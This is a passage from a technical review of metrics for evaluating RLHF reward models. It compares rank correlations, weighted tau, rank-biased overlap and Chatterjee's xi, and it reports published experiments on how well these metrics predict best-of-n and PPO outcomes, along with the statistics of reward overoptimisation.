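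A few extreme scores can greatly reduce recovery while barely changing accuracy. Suppose a reward model with an r of 0.707 is changed so that it gives a random 1% of responses enormous scores regardless of their quality. Its accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.5%, because few pairs include such a response. But best-of-n picks one of them whenever it appears, and the chance that none appears is 0.99ⁿ. Recovery is therefore 0.67 for n = 5, 0.51 for n = 32 and 0.05 for n = 256.

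A few extreme responses can make Pearson fail while barely changing tau. Xu and colleagues analyse normal data in which a small share of points has a vastly larger spread on both scales. Over a long list, Pearson approaches the correlation among those points alone, however few they are. If 2% of responses have this larger spread and their two scores are unrelated, Pearson falls from 0.71 to nearly zero, while tau falls only from 0.5 to 0.48.

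For best-of-n, what matters is how good the highest-scoring responses are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected gold score of the pick as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where Q(u) is the average gold score of responses at quantile u of the reward model's scores. As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ moves towards u = 1. At n = 64, about half the picks come from the top 1% of scores, and a benchmark that averages over all pairs contains very little information about that region. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can fall as n rises only if Q(u) falls somewhere. T shows this on a small scale. In ascending order of T's scores, the gold scores are 2, 5, 6, 10 and 7, so the curve turns down at the end.

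At very large n, the performance of best-of-n depends on the shape of the error distribution. Gui and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the gold score, which has a fixed maximum, plus an independent error. An extremely high score could come from a good response with a large error or a poor response with a slightly larger one. With normal errors, the slightly larger error is so much less likely that an extreme score is strong evidence of a good response, and best-of-n keeps improving towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the slightly larger error is almost as likely, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a good response, and best-of-n eventually does no better than choosing at random.

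Normal errors can also cause problems if their size depends on response quality. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n could do worse than random choice in simulations where the errors were largest for the worst responses. In one case, the gold score fell as n grew even though the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. Applying the normal conversion to that accuracy would have given a predicted recovery of 0.86 at every n.

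*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which the reward model makes normally distributed errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors. The reward models it examined had light-tailed scores, so the paper attributes the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed to errors that depend on response quality.

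Errors among the best responses have a similar effect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) considers a reward that ranks responses perfectly except that it reverses the order of the top share c. If c is 10%, only pairs with both responses in the top tenth are wrong, so accuracy is 99% and tau is 0.98. But the worst response in the top tenth gets the highest score. If the gold scores are normally distributed, best-of-n selection with this reward achieves about 71% of the possible gain at n = 32 and 46% at n = 256. The selected responses are still much better than average, so this error is less harmful than giving high scores to random responses.

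Gui and colleagues checked how common such problems are in 13 reward models on five tasks, using the 32 responses per prompt that Frick and colleagues released. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than the average response. For three of the reward models in these cases, best-of-n did worse than a single random response as soon as n exceeded 1. Plain ranking accuracy still predicted where a lower n would help on new prompts almost as well as a statistic for the top eighth did (areas under the curve of 0.972 and 0.983, where 0.5 is chance). Reward models with bad top choices evidently tended to rank badly overall, so accuracy was more useful here than the constructed examples suggest.

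Ties can also make the conversions inaccurate. For Landesberg's judge, the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 converts to a tau of 0.17, but the average tau-b was 0.26, probably in part because tau-b's denominator shrinks when many pairs are tied.

### Metrics in between

Several coefficients use the whole ranking but give more weight to the top. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, weights each pair in Kendall's tau and recommends using the sum of the reciprocals of the two items' ranks. In a gold ranking of five, the pair A–B has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and D–E has 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. Weighted tau is the weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight, which is 9.13 here. T has one discordant pair, A–B, so its weighted tau is (9.13 − 2 × 1.5)/9.13 = 0.67, compared with 0.90 for L.

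Vigna adds the weights of the two items in each pair because multiplying them would barely penalize swapping the first and last items in a long list. If neither ranking is the reference, Vigna computes the coefficient twice, taking the weights from each ranking in turn, and averages the results. With a gold ranking, the weights come from that ranking alone, so no averaging is needed.

Vigna's main example ranks about four million Wikipedia pages by different measures of importance. Two measures based on distances between pages had a tau of 0.92, although one put well-known subjects at the top and the other put obscure villages and lists there. Tau was high because the measures mostly agreed on the order of the less important pages, and nearly all pairs consist of such pages. Weighted tau, which gives more weight to the top pages, was 0.28. Low-ranked items have less influence on tau when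 there are only five responses, but their influence could matter with hundreds.

Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced for search results, compares the top of two lists at every depth. At depth d, the agreement A(d) is the share of the top d responses that both rankings have in common. The measure is the weighted sum

[(1 − p)/p]·Σ A(d)·pᵈ,

where p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decline. Identical rankings score 1. Webber and colleagues designed it for lists that are incomplete or only partly overlap, a problem that doesn't arise when a reward model and a gold standard rank the same responses. For five responses, agreement is 1 at depth 5 and stays there in the table below.

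Rank-biased overlap also requires a choice about how to treat ties. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) develops three versions of the measure. The one for comparisons with a reference ranking averages the agreement over every way of breaking the ties. In the paper's tests, breaking ties by an arbitrary label inflated the scores because tied documents then appeared in the same order in both lists.

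| Ranking | Weighted tau | Overlap, p = 0.5 | Overlap, p = 0.9 | Chatterjee's ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.375 |
| L | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.375 |
| R | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.125 |
| P | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.125 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fully reversed | −1 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Guessing (average) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0 |

Weighted tau separates T from L and moves R above P and Q, but still puts T well ahead of R. Rank-biased overlap depends on p. At 0.5, half the weight is on the top choice, and R scores higher than T. At 0.9, T scores higher than R, and even a fully reversed ranking gets 0.74, because most of the weight is on depths where any two rankings of five responses agree. A value of p suited to long lists of search results is therefore a poor choice for short lists.

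The last column is a coefficient with a different purpose. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, wanted to measure whether one variable is a function of another, even if the relationship rises and then falls. Pearson, Spearman and tau can all be near zero for a perfect U-shaped relationship. To compute ξ for a reward model, list the responses in gold order and write down the reward model's ranks m₁ to mₙ. Without ties,

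ξ = 1 − 3·Σ|mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ| / (n² − 1).

The sum is small if neighbours in the gold ranking are also close together in the reward model's ranking. For a perfect ranking of five responses, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The four steps between them sum to 4, so ξ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, the highest possible score for five responses. A reward model that fully reverses the ranking, putting the worst response first, gets the same score because the steps between 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 also sum to 4.

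The maximum of ξ is (n − 2)/(n + 1), so it approaches 1 only for long lists. The other metrics are equivalent on pairs, but ξ is always zero for two responses, whether their order is right or wrong.

The coefficient also depends on which ranking comes first. P's ξ is 0.125 when the responses are sorted by gold rank, but −0.125 when they are sorted by P's rank and the sum uses their gold ranks. Chatterjee made ξ asymmetric deliberately, because one variable can be a function of another without the reverse being true. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) makes the same distinction between ξ and coefficients that measure whether two variables rise together.

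Wen and colleagues included ξ among the metrics they tested, with the responses in gold order. If every reward model in a comparison is clearly better than chance, few rankings will be close to fully reversed, and a high ξ will usually mean good agreement. But ξ alone cannot show that a reward model is better than chance, because it does not give the direction of the relationship. A second metric, such as tau, is needed for that.

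## Which metric predicts the optimised policy

The metrics can disagree sharply about invented reward models, but a developer needs to know which metric best predicts how good a policy becomes after optimisation against a real one. This is expensive to test because each reward model provides only one data point and, for reinforcement learning, requires a whole training run. The broadest comparison of metrics is *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which Wen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025.

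### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues collected 112,400 preference pairs from public datasets and trained ten reward models on them, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each reward model, they reversed the labels of a different random share of the pairs. Each of the ten then served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of gold and tested models without human raters.

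They optimised a policy, again the same Llama 3 model, on 2,733 prompts from *RewardBench*, using both best-of-n and PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so nothing held the policy close to its starting point. To estimate policy regret, they computed what they call the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (gold score after optimising against the tested model − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising against the gold model − starting gold score).

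Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means no regret, and 0 means optimisation achieved nothing. For best-of-n, the ratio equals recovery computed from average gains over all prompts.

They then used each metric to grade the reward models on five responses per prompt, and measured how well the grades predicted the ratio. The first two columns of figures below are Spearman correlations across reward models. The number after each ± is the spread over 64 resamplings of the test data. For the last column, they took the reward model with the highest grade on each metric and looked up the rank of its best-of-n policy among the nine.

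| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO | Reciprocal rank of the top-graded model's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 | 0.657 |
| Spearman | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 | 0.664 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 | 0.667 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 | 0.648 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 | 0.646 |
| Recovery | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 | 0.663 |
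| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 | 0.614 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 | 0.649 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 | 0.364 |
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 | 0.586 |

Calibration error compares the preference probabilities implied by a reward model's score gaps with how often the higher-scoring response is better, and it predicted almost nothing. Picking one of the nine reward models at random would average 0.31 in the last column, so the best metrics are about halfway between chance and always finding the best policy.

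### Gaps no larger than the noise

Wen and colleagues conclude that ξ generally did best. It leads tau-b by 0.012 for best-of-n and 0.002 for PPO, but its own spread is 0.026. Excluding calibration error, all the five-response metrics fall within 0.027 of one another for best-of-n and 0.030 for PPO.

Without ties, tau-b and accuracy would have equal correlations with the ratio, so the gaps of 0.009 and 0.015 in the table must come from ties or sampling. If the 64 resamplings were independent, averaging over them would reduce the sampling error to about 0.002, and ties would be the more likely cause. Neither cause reflects a difference in what the metrics measure, yet the gaps are larger than the differences between Pearson, Spearman and tau-b.

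The ± figures also leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of reward models. For any one gold model, a correlation covers only nine tested models, and the Spearman correlation of nine points in random order has a standard deviation of 0.35. Averaging over ten gold models reduces this uncertainty less than averaging over independent data would, because the same ten models serve as both gold and tested models. Another set of ten could easily shift all the figures in the table, and perhaps change the order of the metrics.

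The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of metric. On the original *RewardBench* pairs, with one pair per prompt, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with the best-of-n results, higher than that of any five-response metric in the table. Its correlation with the PPO results was 0.610, lower than that of every five-response metric except calibration error. The original pairs came from many language models, but when Wen and colleagues built pairs from a single model's responses, the best-of-n correlation ranged from 0.644 to 0.703 depending on the model. Responses from the policy's own starting model gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO (0.648).

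The quality of the two responses in a pair also mattered. Pairs of an average response and a worse one best predicted best-of-n results, while pairs of a good response and an average one better predicted PPO results. The best-of-n finding is a little surprising, because best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking.

For best-of-n, it also helped to test the reward model on the same kind of prompt that the policy would be judged on. Success on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.288 with accuracy on ordinary chat prompts. This pattern did not hold in PPO, where the correlation between accuracy and success on mathematics was only 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because they all update the same policy.

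### More responses or more prompts

Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses in the test and varied how many each prompt received, to separate the benefit of longer rankings from that of extra data. More responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. One reason is that five responses to one prompt give ten pairs, whereas five responses split two to a prompt give two pairs, with one response left over.

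People who build test sets pay for judgements, however, and sorting five responses by pairwise comparison can take seven comparisons even with the most efficient method. A budget of 7,000 comparisons would therefore rank five responses to each of about 1,000 prompts, or label a single pair for each of 7,000 prompts.

Wen and colleagues simulated this trade-off with annotators who made errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The annotators ordered two responses correctly 73% of the time when their gold scores differed by half a point, and 88% of the time when they differed by a full point. A sorting algorithm used these noisy comparisons to build each ranking. With the number of comparisons fixed, adding responses still helped to predict best-of-n results, but the benefit soon faded when that number was small. For PPO, adding responses gave no significant advantage. The case for full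 rankings is thus strongest when gold scores are cheap, for example when another model supplies them.

### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

Flipping labels produces an unusual kind of bad reward model, because with unlimited data it would still learn the right order, only with smaller score gaps. Suppose judges prefer one response to another 90% of the time. If 15% of the labels are flipped at random, the preference in the data falls to 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10% = 78%, and the score gap the model would learn falls from 2.2 points to 1.3. The flips pull every probability towards 50% but never change which response is ahead.

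The ten reward models therefore differ mainly in random error. They all started from the same language model and were trained on the same texts, so if they shared a bias, such as favouring long answers, the gold model would have it too and it would not be counted as an error. Publicly available reward models differ in their training data, base models and biases, so a metric that works well for sorting ten versions of one model by noise may work less well for them.

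Even among the ten, models with similar accuracy could behave differently. Gold scores hardly fell as best-of-n optimisation increased when the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, but they dropped noticeably for almost every tested model when it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy alone can't predict overoptimisation.

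### Ranking language models instead of responses

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al.) used human judges and found that accuracy best predicted the quality of the trained policy, while Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with it. This seems at first to contradict the table.

Nine well-known reward models each scored 16 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and the response at a randomly drawn place in its ranking became the "rejected" one. A separate copy of Llama was then trained on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit preference pairs without generating new responses during training. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the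 nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

In this experiment, Frick and colleagues used each reward model's preferences to rank 20 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and correlated that ranking with the one from human votes. The Spearman and Kendall figures are therefore correlations across language models, not averages of per-prompt correlations between rankings of responses.

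A reward model needs different skills for ranking language models than for training one. All 16 training responses to a prompt came from the same model, so knowing that GPT-4 usually writes better answers than a small Llama did not help in choosing among them. A ranking of 20 language models also gives only a coarse comparison of reward models, because it contains just 190 pairs. Athene-RM-70B put 17 pairs in the wrong order (tau 0.821), and the smaller Athene-RM-8B put 21 in the wrong order (tau 0.779). That difference of four pairs is weak evidence for comparing them, whereas their accuracies, 66.6% and 64.6%, are based on about 16,000 human judgements.

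The human preference data had two responses per prompt, so per-prompt Spearman and tau would be equivalent to accuracy. Accuracy did best in this experiment, so the result favours per-prompt measures over system rankings. It can't show which coefficient is best with three or more responses per prompt.

The part of the benchmark with 32 responses per prompt, marked right or wrong, comes closer to that comparison. Pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a right response scores higher than a wrong one) were the best predictors here. Both predicted better than the gold score of the reward model's pick in best-of-32. This is somewhat surprising, because DPO trained on each reward model's top choice. Frick and colleagues suggest that measures of best-of-n performance may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

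Nine reward models are too few for firm conclusions. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. The original Llama scored 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained policies. The highest correlation for accuracy, 0.80, came from using each reward model's results near its weakest category of prompt instead of its average. With nine data points, the 95% interval is about 0.29 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.80, and −0.66 to 0.66 for a correlation of zero. Frick and colleagues also tried 12 metrics in 12 domains, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to chance.

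### Strict accuracy or average pairs

Mathematics gives a cleaner gold standard than votes because an answer is right or wrong. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 test designs using 14 reward models and two policies. It tested how well each design's scores predicted the results of best-of-64 sampling and PPO, and a measure of overoptimisation.

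To measure overoptimisation, they sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems and plotted curves for the tested reward model's score and the true result as best-of-n optimisation increased. The measure is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-result curve, so zero is ideal. It needs more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so a test that predicts it with less computation would be useful.

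Two of their scoring rules correspond to metrics in this report. Strict accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if every right response scores higher than every wrong one. With one right response, this is top-1 accuracy. The other rule averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong response, so it is pairwise accuracy on the pairs that have a gold order. The table gives each rule's squared correlation (r²) with overoptimisation, which is measured against correct answers.

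| Right and wrong responses | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human, 1 from a base GPT-4 | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o, 1 from a random model | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o, 9 from random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| The same | Average of pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 and 3 from random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |
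| The same | Average of pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row uses the design of *RewardBench*'s mathematics section, and it predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.03). The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (pieces of words) and skipped steps, while the wrong answers were wordier, so a reward model could tell them apart by style. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step, which raised the average to 407 tokens, and took the wrong answers from a variety of models. r² rose to 0.82 with still only one pair per prompt, a far larger gain than any change of scoring rule produced.

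Strict accuracy predicted overoptimisation better than the pairwise average did. It correlated strongly with best-of-n results but less strongly with PPO results. Kim and colleagues explain that PPO depends more on a stable signal than on a perfectly strict ranking. One design had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results (a correlation of about 0.91), while another that tracked overoptimisation more closely had an r² of 0.74 (a correlation of 0.86). With 14 reward models, the 95% interval for the second correlation is about 0.61 to 0.95, so the difference could easily be chance.

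In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, mean reciprocal rank was a slightly worse predictor of best-of-n results than tau-b. Measures of the top choice would be expected to work better for best-of-n, and measures of the whole ranking for PPO, which learns from every response it samples. But a measure that uses one pick per prompt discards data, which may cancel out the advantage of measuring the top choice directly.

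*RewardBench 2* also uses top-1 accuracy for most prompts, and its correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n results is among the strongest in this literature. The rankings in *IF-RewardBench* also matched best-of-8 results closely. For PPO, Malik and colleagues describe *RewardBench 2* scores only as a helpful signal. They found that a policy could turn out much worse if its reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even when that reward model had a high score. Wen and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their experiments, because all their reward models and policies started from the same Llama 3 model.

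### Scores too close together to learn from

Reinforcement learning can also fail when the reward model makes no ranking errors. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues trace this to reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses the policy is likely to write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

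Take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number θ(y) for each response and gives the response a probability π(y) proportional to exp θ(y). Let r̄ be the average score under the policy. The slope of the average score with respect to θ(y) is

π(y)·(r(y) − r̄).

If all likely responses have nearly the same score, r(y) − r̄ is close to zero for each of them and training barely changes the policy. Squaring the slopes and summing them gives Σπ(y)²(r(y) − r̄)². Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this sum is at most the variance of the scores. The steepest slope is therefore at most their standard deviation.

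This alone would allow a slow start followed by rapid progress. Razin and colleagues prove that progress stays slow, for language models in general and not just this simple policy. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the gold score by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

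None of the four metrics measures reward variance. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive number c multiplies the reward variance by c² but doesn't change Pearson's r. It also preserves the order of the responses and any ties, so Spearman, tau-b, reciprocal rank, pairwise accuracy and recovery stay the same too.

The running example shows how much this can matter. If the simple policy starts out equally likely to write each of the five responses, the average gold score initially rises at a rate of

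Σ(r(y) − r̄)(g(y) − ḡ)/25,

where g is the gold score and ḡ its average. This is one fifth of the covariance between the two sets of scores.

| Reward model | Pearson | Spearman | Tau | Reciprocal rank | Initial rate of gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order, scores from 5 to 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Perfect order, scores from 5.00 to 4.96 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0072 |
| T | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
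| R | 0.11 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.08 |

R orders most pairs incorrectly, but at first it improves the policy 11 times as fast as the perfect model with compressed scores. Pearson's r does not reflect this difference in speed because it divides the covariance by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, which helps determine how fast the policy learns.

A developer can easily correct uniform compression by multiplying the scores by 100. (In the usual objective, this has the same effect as making the KL penalty 100 times weaker and the learning rate 100 times higher.) Uneven compression is harder to fix. A reward model may score good answers many points above gibberish but almost the same as one another, so only small score differences remain once the policy has stopped writing gibberish.

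Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so differences in units don't explain their results. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth was the gold model with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

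| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, as the covariance formula would suggest. For the first couple of passes, some of the trained reward models raised the gold score more than the gold model did, whose variance was only 0.256.

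The negative correlation for the policy's own responses depends on the artificial sixth model. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance and accuracy on those responses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects among them. The results also describe early training. In longer runs, the gold score stopped rising sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also reached a given gold score while moving less from the starting policy.

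High variance is no substitute for accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most but did not produce the best gold scores. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so results from a single policy are hard to generalise. *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, checks its rankings with best-of-n and PPO on a single 0.5-billion-parameter model. It uses such a small policy so that any improvement comes from the reward model and not from the policy's own ability, but a different reward model might be best for a larger policy.

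The variance problem does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. It also does not affect the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, which used each reward model only to choose pairs by rank. Neither can therefore show how a reward model with compressed scores would perform in PPO.

### Ranking errors that do little harm

All these metrics penalise departures from the gold ranking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that some departures have no effect on reinforcement learning and that a few speed it up.

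The formula for the slope, π(y)·(r(y) − r̄), explains how. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise. Their gold scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The slope is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training on the true scores therefore pushes up the mediocre response 26 times as hard, and the policy can keep favouring it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would steer the policy directly towards the excellent one.

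Errors among poor responses usually have little effect, because training makes any response that scores below the policy's average less likely. Shang and colleagues use this to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count an error if every rejected response scores below the reward model's average score for the policy's own responses. In the running example, model L reverses D and E, which it scores 1 and 2. Both scores are below its average of 3, so harm-aware accuracy would not count the error. It would count T's reversal of A and B, which T scores 4 and 5. Like measures that weight the top of the ranking more heavily, it distinguishes L from T, which have the same tau. But multiplying the scores by a positive number multiplies the average too, so harm-aware accuracy can't detect compressed scores.

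Four policies were trained against each of 13 public reward models, three times each, with another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently improve the prediction. In the main experiments, no version of accuracy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.4 with the increase in gold score, and some correlations were negative.

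That is far below the 0.67 that Wen and colleagues found for accuracy with PPO. The choice of reward models is a likely reason, though the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the training algorithm. Wen and colleagues used ten copies of one model with different amounts of label noise, so their models differed mainly in how noisy they were, which accuracy measures well. The thirteen public models also differ in their biases and in how far apart their scores are.

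*R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, found similarly weak Pearson correlations, from 0.22 to 0.38, between accuracy on three benchmarks and the average performance of the trained policies. On one of these benchmarks, a score that also took the quality of the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95. The comparison included both existing models and models that the researchers had trained to reason better. If the latter had higher scores and also produced better policies, the difference between the two groups could account for much of the correlation.
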